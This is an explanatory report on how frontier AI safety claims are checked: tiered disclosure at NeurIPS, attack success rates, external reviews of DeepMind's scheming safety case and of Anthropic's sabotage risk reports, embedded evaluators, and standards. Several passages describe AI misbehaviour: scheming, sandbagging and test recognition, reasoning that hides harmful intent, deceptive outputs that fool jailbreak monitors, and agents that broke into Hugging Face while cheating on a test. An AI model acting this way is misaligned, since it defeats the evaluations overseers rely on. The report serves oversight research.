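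In the controlled tier, a panel of five to seven people would inspect the artefacts on a secure system run by a host such as a national AI safety institute, then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate this would take 40 to 60 hours per paper, or about eight per panel member, compared with the roughly two hours BMJ reviewers spent on a manuscript. A pilot would cover at most five papers per conference. For artefacts with no hazardous content, one expert could replace the panel.

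Sanctions would depend on the offence. Authors who gave a weak reason for their choice of tier would have to revise it. If they refused a different tier, the summary review would downgrade the claim and the published paper would carry the label "Restricted Claim". NeurIPS would reject a paper outright if its authors had asked for confidential treatment without a good-faith reason.

Several other rules are meant to prevent gaming. The capability rule applies to models of any size, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping a dangerous model small. Reviewers would check whether the tier fitted the claim, and the panel could move harmless material into the public tier. The conference's senior organisers would choose the host by subject, so authors could not pick a lenient one. But the inventory requires authors to list only the claims they make, not every test they ran, so a developer could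 run ten tests and report only the one that went well.

### A claim about biological weapons in each tier

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the tiers with an invented paper, whose main claim is that a model called Frontier-7B gives no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) uplift above a set threshold. The example works the same way for biological weapons alone.

To make this claim in the public tier, the developer would have to publish the 2,400 prompts behind it, but prompts good enough to detect dangerous help with a pathogen might themselves help someone make one. The developer can instead publish the claim that safety training raised the refusal rate on public prompts from 71% to 94%, a gain of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 26.7). Anyone could rerun the test behind that claim. But a model that refuses familiar prompts may still help a user who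 rewords them, so the result does not show that the model gives no uplift.

In the controlled tier, the invented panel would receive the 2,400 prompts, the grading model's instructions, the score for every prompt, the threshold and the reason for it, and access to the exact version tested. The panel would find the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but would note that the grading model disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts. It would also note that the developer did not test the model as an agent with tools, and that nobody checked whether the model recognised it was being tested.

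At the same rate of disagreement, the grading model and the humans would differ on about 190 of the 2,400 responses. If most of those were dangerous answers that the grading model had passed, the true result could be above the threshold. The developer did not allow for such errors in its calculation, yet the panel called the evidence adequate. A reader who saw only the label "Confidentially Reviewed" would not know about this omission.

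The invented panel also overlooks a mismatch between the paper's title and its scope statement. The title credits safety training with keeping uplift below the threshold, but the developer tested a version of the model altered to refuse less. A low score from that version is mainly evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and little evidence of whether the safety training works.

If the developer could not show the prompts even to the panel, the claim would move to the restricted tier. The paper could then report that the company ran a test and saw no cause for concern, but it could not conclude that the model is below the threshold or use the test to justify a release.

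### Objections to the proposal

One of the five objections Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that the most important evidence is too dangerous to share. They reply that experts already review patient records and newly discovered software flaws in confidence. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. This is a good answer for most artefacts. But the proposal itself says that live tests of CBRN uplift, which are the evidence behind some of the most serious claims, may be too sensitive even for a panel. The restricted tier would stop NeurIPS from endorsing those claims but would not help anyone check them.

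Developers may also not need NeurIPS, since governments will read the system cards they publish. The counterargument is that companies submit their most significant technical work to the conference because peer review gives it a legitimacy that company reports lack. That may be true of training methods, but most safety claims appear in system cards, which the rules would not cover. Vishwarupe and colleagues in effect concede this by limiting the proposal to claims whose authors want peer reviewers' approval.

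Strict rules could drive companies away. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that developers already combine public reports with confidential sharing, and that a refusal to share evidence even in confidence is informative. The Transparency Index provides a rough test of whether stricter demands reduce participation. In 2024, 14 companies submitted the detailed reports the researchers requested, but in 2025, with stricter questions, only seven did. The stricter questions may not be the reason for the drop, since one company said its team was too busy and another said it was not an AI developer. Still, companies do drop out of voluntary schemes, which leaves readers with little to review.

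Another objection is that a test can be reproducible and still have little to do with real use, because attackers adapt and the product differs from the version tested. A scope statement helps modestly by making this gap visible. A customer who reads that a coding agent passed an offline test without tools knows what the developer left untested, but still cannot predict what the agent will do on the company's computers.

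Confidential review also creates risks, as panel members may favour the industry or leak secrets. Under the proposed rules, members would step aside if they had published with the authors in the past five years or received funding from the developer in the past two. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. The panel is also supposed not to know who the authors are, but people with access to a frontier model could often guess which developer made it. The reply is weakest on leaks, because access logs can help trace a leak but cannot undo one, and instructions for making a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer than most trade secrets.

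The inventory and scope statement avoid the problems with secrecy. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose introducing both a year before the panel, and they estimate that a full inventory may take authors several hours.

### Why disclosed scores may not be comparable

Even with full disclosure, readers could not always compare one model's safety with another's. Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined comparisons of these rates in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (2025), another NeurIPS position paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise it as showing that many published comparisons use rates measured in different ways, and that the differences often come from how researchers measured success rather than how good the attacks were.

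For the same attack on the same model, the number of attempts per prompt can have a large effect on the reported success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. A team that tries each prompt once will report a success rate of about 2%. A team that tries each prompt ten times, and counts it as a success if any attempt works, will report about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 100 attempts per prompt, the reported rate will be about 87%.

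If both teams disclose the number of attempts, a reader can roughly correct for it, but other differences are harder to correct for. One team may have chosen more dangerous requests, or may count every answer that is not a refusal while the other counts only usable instructions. No formula converts one team's rate into the other's, so somebody has to test both models again with the same prompts, number of attempts and grading rules. This requires access to the models as well as the papers.

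A shared protocol can still produce the wrong answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) in which frontier models gave dishonest responses that fooled every jailbreak monitor that judged only the model's output. A reviewer who reran such a test with all the original artefacts would probably get the same wrong score.

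## External review of safety cases and risk reports

A reviewer can rerun a test to check whether a developer reported the result correctly, but has to examine the developer's whole argument to judge whether the result supports its conclusion. Outside experts have begun to do this with safety cases and with risk reports, in which developers publish their own assessments of their models' risks and the protections in place. One team reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind almost entirely from public documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to unpublished material, and in October 2026 some of its staff began working inside the company.

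### DeepMind's argument about covert harm

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, whatever its goals were, because it lacked the necessary abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out this argument and looked for weaknesses in each part.

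DeepMind's first premise is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and what setting it is working in. Its second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Together, the premises imply that the model cannot cause severe harm, so a critic has to dispute a premise or the meaning of its terms. DeepMind supported the first premise with earlier papers and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on tasks that stand in for real situations.

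Suppose a safety case argues that a model lacks two abilities, and lacking either one would be enough for the argument to hold. If tests leave a 10% chance that the model has each ability, and these chances are independent, the chance that it has both is only 1%. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests would distort both sets of results, and the chance that it has both could then be close to 10%.

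### How the reviewers worked

The team had six members with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation. Each member spent about a day a week on the review for three months, for a team total of about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that comes from safety-critical engineering. Its users look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. They accept a case only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The review had seven steps:

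1. The members studied the method and its notation, which divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence.
2. Each member read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early.
3. The team checked what the case covered, which decision it supported and whether each step followed logically. Two members took one branch of the argument each, then criticised each other's work.
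4. They drew up their own description of the system, because DeepMind's paper did not contain one.
5. They listed ways in which the model could lead to severe harm and worked out four in detail.
6. They searched for counter-examples, read the papers DeepMind had cited and judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the parts of the case that matter most.

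They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural tendency to look for evidence that it is safe.

Barrett and colleagues credit the method with revealing important concerns, but it is hard to tell how much it added. Many of the problems already appeared in the notes from the members' first reading, and the more experienced members found them more easily. No second team used a different method for comparison. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, also helped devise Assurance 2.0.

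### What they found

The main claim was too vague to check. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm" or specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. To continue, the reviewers chose their own threshold for severe harm: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

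The reviewers also questioned how long the conclusion would hold. DeepMind applied it to the model's immediate successors within four months. But developers work to improve planning and creative problem-solving because these make a model more useful, and stealth depends partly on both. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the safety case.

The reviewers' most important objection is to the premise about stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the same rare skill. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed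 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases one bad change passed through ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it.

Both examples have weaknesses. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and the CrowdStrike outage might not count under that description either. Both incidents were also accidents, and a company may be better at stopping deliberate sabotage than at catching mistakes. Still, the reviewers claim only that DeepMind did not establish its premise. One clear counter-example is enough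 to support that claim, but whether the CrowdStrike outage is one depends on the definition of severe harm, which DeepMind did not give.

Two members weighed each test result by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded the support in words because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. The grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. The two members found the exercise a useful discipline, but the grades did not help the review much.

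The counter-cases combine such doubts into larger arguments:

- **Evaluations.** DeepMind did not show that the model was trying its best on the tests, and the situational-awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour. In the reviewers' view, behavioural tests of a model whose inner workings nobody understands cannot justify a high-stakes decision on their own.
- **Human oversight.** DeepMind did not specify what oversight consisted of in practice. The comparison with employees is also doubtful, because AI systems can produce more work than people can realistically check.
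- **The organisation.** DeepMind presented evidence about the model but none about how the company builds and manages it. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect both.

DeepMind made much of this criticism possible by publishing the case and the tests and by naming several defeaters itself. The reviewers found the case more explicit about its structure than most public arguments for releasing a frontier model. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make a release decision. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research. They did not test the model themselves, so their findings do not establish whether it was dangerous.

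### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Barrett and colleagues spent part of their time reconstructing missing information. They write that with closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for that information. METR had much closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's assessments of sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe.

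METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report, including passages it planned to remove from the public version, along with an internal review and other unpublished evidence. The two organisations discussed the report in a joint chat channel. METR judged whether the passages to be removed were really sensitive and told readers which of them affected its conclusions.

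METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had withheld any information that researchers would consider essential. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. Much of the review still relied on trusting Anthropic, because METR had only this one interview and could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

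Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic partly relied on that reasoning to detect bad intentions. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave the harmful parts out. In one of its checklist answers, Anthropic told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public version could not have prompted this correction, because the checklist answers were confidential.

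METR published two more reviews in 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* is about Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is about the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6, sabotage (March 2026) | Opus 4.6, automated research (May 2026) |
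|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evidence | Full report, internal review, sample test data, checklist answers, one interview | Full report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Supplement with survey questions and monitoring results, plus material from the March review |
| Main disagreement | The model might have misaligned aims that never appear in its written reasoning | The model may recognise tests, and Anthropic has little evidence of the limits of its abilities | A staff survey cannot establish that risk is very low |
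| Conclusion | Agrees that risk is very low | Agrees that risk is very low but not negligible | Agrees that risk is very low, but not that Anthropic's evidence shows it |
| Changes between drafts | Significant issues fell from six to three, and minor ones from 17 to nine | METR dropped two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised its report | METR dropped one significant and one minor issue in expectation of a revision |
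| Anthropic's control over publication | Checked for confidential information and changed nothing | Could veto the review; METR reworded one point to protect confidential details | Could veto the review; no redactions |

The staff survey is an example of the problems METR caught. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three called this likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the answer of an employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low.

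METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and so wrote one review of the original report and another that assumed the correction. On its web page, METR (2026) advises readers to use the review of the original report. This is sensible, because a review of only the corrected text doesn't show everything the reviewer achieved.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times. The risks may really have been very low. But three agreements are weak evidence that the process is reliable, because nobody knows whether METR would have noticed a dangerous model. A company could test this by giving reviewers a report with planted errors, as medical journals have done.

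The two 2026 conclusions also depend on evidence from public use, which is not available to someone deciding whether to release a model. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it stated that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but its own tests and months of public use persuaded it.

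METR can also gather its own evidence instead of starting from a developer's argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR reports that the four companies gave it more direct access to unpublished information and more editorial independence than evaluators had in earlier work. This kind of assessment can cover risks that a developer's own report omits, but a company has to agree to take part.

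### Who decides whether a review happens

Anthropic publishes its risk reports under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. In the report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, may also request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and thinks it should at least do so next time.

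When review is optional, readers cannot learn much from its absence, because the company may have expected criticism or may have had no time. A fixed review schedule would remove this doubt and stop a company from seeking review only for its strongest reports.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Outside testers had usually examined the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this was too late to catch recent incidents. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures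 as much as on its model. A tester who sees only the model cannot check whether the company monitors every use of it.

Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests in a six-week pilot, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded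 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer outside evaluators quite different terms. The French technology site Clubic reported METR's arrangement with Anthropic in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI, as does UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

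| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six staff, with a desk and company equipment | Six staff for four months |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
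| What the company can withhold | Customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers and, usually, model architecture | Information that is technically hard to provide, a security risk or intellectual property, but nothing merely because it is unfavourable |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it goes too far | Apollo publishes its own conclusions and can explain the limits on its work; OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence |

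METR had said in both of its 2026 reviews that it wanted to end Anthropic's general veto, and the new terms do so. Apollo can reach a conclusion that is unwelcome to OpenAI but may be unable to publish enough evidence to convince anyone. It has the right to explain these limits, which helps readers distinguish a weak finding from one whose supporting evidence OpenAI has withheld.

Critics think OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI responds in the same report (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.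 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and considers their projects valuable, but agrees that the access is not what Altman pledged.

Narrow access may be enough to check a narrow claim, but it is a bigger problem when evaluators do not know what to look for. Von Arx argues that conversations with employees reveal these blind spots, but formal access to staff is of little use if they do not feel safe talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, one of the two reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

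### Payment and independence

By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward fit for these criteria. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Payment for the evaluation alone creates some pressure to please the client, and a separate partnership adds to it because a harsh report could then cost the evaluator much more than one contract.

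Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This removes the direct payment, but a nonprofit whose work is studying unreleased models still needs the companies to keep giving it access. It also needs donors who can sustain the work, and their funding limits how many evaluations it can do.

Evaluators who work for several companies bring useful experience from one to another, but each company worries that they will also reveal its secrets. Anthropic gives this as a reason for withholding details of its model architecture. METR's embedded team also works in isolation, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see its work. This isolation protects secrets, but it means the team gets less advice from colleagues who might spot a mistake.

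### Time before release and the effect of a negative finding

DeepMind claimed that its conclusion would hold for only four months. The review of DeepMind's paper took three months and appeared nearly a year after the paper did. METR was faster in early 2026. It received the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February and returned a draft review two weeks later. But its review of the automated-research section appeared in May, when Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months, and did not cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

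Evaluators who already know a company's systems could work faster and raise problems while the developer can still change the model. They could also inform decisions made before release, which matter because a model may do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Feakins and colleagues note that one 2024 framework for AI safety cases suggests developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training. To inform that decision, a reviewer would need access to unfinished versions of the model. Apollo will have such access at OpenAI.

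In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that embedded evaluation programmes may achieve little, even with early access, if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has built.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic decides how to respond unless a law attaches consequences to the audit. Publicity can still influence a company's decisions, because customers and governments read these reviews and the company may not want to release a model that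 METR has called unsafe.

A company could go further by announcing in advance which findings would delay a release. METR's rating scale would make these findings easy to define. METR rates an issue "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion, and none of its three reviews contains one. Anthropic could promise not to release a model while METR has an unresolved critical issue. METR would then have to finish its review before the release, without evidence from months of public use to settle its doubts.

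## What a technical standard requires and what compliance shows

METR decides what counts as a critical issue, and another evaluator might use a different threshold. With a technical standard, a recognised body agrees on requirements or test methods in advance through a set procedure, and every company then follows the same text. Buyers and regulators can compare products without commissioning a review of each one. How much they learn depends on what the text requires, since one standard might require a company to pass a safety test and another to keep good records.

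### Four kinds of standard

A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation, such as deciding who is responsible for each risk. A reporting standard specifies what a document must include. A test-method standard describes how to measure a property, and a performance standard also sets the result a product must reach. The table gives invented requirements of each kind for the coding agent that must not leak its customers' data.

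| Kind of standard | Requirement | What compliance shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Assess the risk of leaks before every release, and name the person who signs off | The company has a procedure and follows it | Whether the assessments are any good |
| Reporting format | Publish the version tested, the number of attempts and the leaks | Readers can see what the company did | Whether it ran a suitable test |
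| Test method | Measure leaks with a set procedure | The score is comparable with other agents' scores | Whether the score is acceptable |
| Performance | Score below a set leak rate on that test | The agent met the limit under test conditions | Whether the limit is right and the test resembles real use |

The performance standard would prohibit selling an agent that leaked passwords in half of its tests, but a company could comply with the first three standards and still sell it if the company had assessed the risk, followed the test procedure and published the score.

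### What a management certificate covers

Two international standards bodies jointly published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, at the end of 2023. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, a company that follows it must assign responsibilities, assess its risks, record its decisions, monitor how its systems perform and act when something goes wrong. Private certification bodies, not the standards bodies, audit companies and return to check that they still comply. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certification bodies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that its first follow-up check, a year after certification, produced no findings.

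Suppose a company forbids releasing a model until the head of safety has signed a risk assessment. An auditor can check several past releases for the signatures. If they are all there, the company has followed its rule, even if the assessments relied on tests too weak to detect the danger. Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a framework and checklist that "does not mandate specific AI controls". The auditing firm EY CertifyPoint states on a certificate for a different standard, the general one for quality management, that the certificate gives no assurance about the organisation's performance, because auditors examine only samples, and that it does not authorise anyone to label a product.

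Several frontier developers hold the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its scope differs between them. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the widest scope, a management system for the company's "consumer and business AI products and models". Google's certificate covers customer products, listed as Google Cloud, the Workspace office software and the Gemini app. The list does not include Google DeepMind, which develops the models. Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for its "AI management system" without naming a model or product. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), has no scope statement either, though customers can request the company's compliance documents.

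Other certificates are for particular services or model families. Microsoft has one for its 365 Copilot assistants and has announced certification for the models it offers through its Azure cloud and for a security assistant. The AWS certificate covers four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use other companies' models. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, describe one for the management system behind IBM's Granite models. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards the company "references". This is a much weaker claim than certification, because a company can refer to a standard without being audited.

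A customer will learn little about a particular model from any of these. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the security and privacy certificates that apply to each product, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. It is also hard to tell from product lists whether a certificate covers a model that only the developer's staff use.

Anthropic had held its certificate for about a year when it reported that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 met a danger threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR discovered this by examining the survey itself, which is different from confirming that a company assesses its risks. The certificate is better evidence for the organisational part of a safety claim, such as a promise by the seller of the coding agent to install the version it checked and to read the logs. An auditor who returns every year can find out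 whether the seller still does both.

### How a European standard gains legal force

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under EU law, a standard gains a special legal effect only once it is harmonised, meaning that European bodies have written or adapted it at the European Commission's request and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the procedure, which is easiest to follow with a single clause, such as this invented one: "the provider shall record which version of the model produced each output".

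The Commission first sends a request that identifies the legal provisions needing support, the kind of document it wants and the target dates. CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations that received the request for the AI Act, accepted it in May 2023. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and its working groups then draft the text with delegates from national standards bodies.

The committee uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. If it changed "shall record" to "should record", a provider could keep no record of versions and still comply. The committee also marks each part of the text as normative (it counts towards compliance) or informative (it only helps the reader).

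Annex Z then maps the requirements to provisions of the law. The invented clause would be mapped to Article 12 of the AI Act, which covers record-keeping. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine the mapping, and they would have reason to object if the committee had matched a legal duty with only a "should". The draft then goes to the national standards bodies for comment, a stage called the enquiry, and afterwards for a formal vote. A draft on quality management had reached the enquiry by October 2025, six months after the original deadline for the whole set.

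A standard adopted by vote has legal effect only once it is cited. A provider that follows a cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. Other providers may use a different method, but they have to show that it is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai see this shift in the burden of proof as the main reason to have standards. Without them, every provider would decide for itself what evidence to offer, and every assessor would have to work out what that evidence meant.

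The presumption covers only the provisions in the annex, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens it and makes lawsuits more likely. The presumption also doesn't mean that an outsider has examined the product. EU product law has several routes for conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements. Some involve an outside body, while in others the provider checks its own work, and a provider can rely on a harmonised standard whichever route it takes.

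### Getting two laboratories to agree

A test method is of little use in a standard unless independent laboratories get matching results when they apply it to the same product. This is difficult for AI even when every laboratory follows the instructions, because a model generates text partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. A laboratory can fix the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices), the software version and the hardware. But it is then testing the model under conditions that customers never see, because real products run across many machines under changing loads.

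Sampling adds more variation. Suppose two laboratories each draw 500 harmful prompts at random from the same large collection, and the model's true refusal rate is 94%. Their scores could easily differ by two or three percentage points by chance alone. If the pass mark is also 94%, each laboratory is about as likely to fail the model as to pass it, so they will reach opposite verdicts about half the time. With a pass mark of 92%, they would disagree only about 5% of the time. The two NeurIPS committees similarly disagreed about borderline papers.

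Bisconti and Galisai define reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation", and want standards to stop treating it as getting the same output twice. A laboratory would first take a baseline measurement with the seed and versions fixed. It would then vary the conditions in ways that imitate real use, and report a confidence interval and how much the results differed between runs and between machines. Providers would supply a packaged test environment so that others could repeat the work. In the example, the refusal rates measured by the two laboratories would have to be within an agreed distance of each other, but answers to individual prompts could differ.

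This deals well with random variation, but a measurement can be stable and still be wrong. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, every laboratory will record the same inflated score.

Updates are a separate difficulty, because a new version may behave differently from the one that passed, and repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers list in advance which changes require a new evaluation, and monitor the product in use for signs that it has drifted. Much then depends on the list, since a provider with a lax one might ship a substantially different model under an old result.

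The acceptable error also depends on the use. A filter for offensive posts can acceptably miss a much larger share of cases than a tool for diagnosing cancer. No single threshold suits both, so Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. General standards would define families of tests, documents and procedures for all AI systems, and standards for each sector would add the thresholds. A clinical standard might take a general test and specify the share of sick patients that a tool must detect, while a railway standard might use the same test with very different limits.

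This division of labour suits a diagnostic tool better than a frontier model. Medicine already has institutions that decide how accurate a diagnostic tool must be. A single frontier model may write code, draft contracts and answer questions about viruses, so no sector's committee is the obvious one to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that where nobody knows the right threshold, a standard could require developers to release a system in stages and watch for harm. That is sensible for frequent, minor failures, but the first sign of harm from a rare catastrophe could come too late.

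### Why "robust" is not yet a requirement

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as certain AI tools used in hiring or policing, to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It sets no metric or threshold and leaves the detail to standards. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the planned standards do not supply enough detail.

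By then, the European bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness, technical report 24029-1. It defines robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances", which no real system could do. The report describes ways to assess neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, but doesn't specify which to use. A second part, on mathematical methods, had not become a European standard, and a third, on attacks and unfamiliar data, was still in preparation. Copyright also restricts access to standards, so researchers often use their own definitions.

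Tamponi and colleagues think that a useful requirement has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"). They compare two published studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer detector against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, in which someone alters an image slightly to cause a mistake. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams used the same measure of accuracy, and both could say they had tested robustness. But a detector that resists tampering may still fail on patients from another country. If a clause required only "robustness", a provider could run whichever test its product was more likely to pass.

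The Commission's request seems to support their complaint. In it, the Commission calls for concrete, verifiable specifications and, where a standard cannot cover every use, at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing between them. The Commission's research centre has asked for a small number of general requirements that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", a combination that Tamponi and colleagues doubt anyone can deliver.

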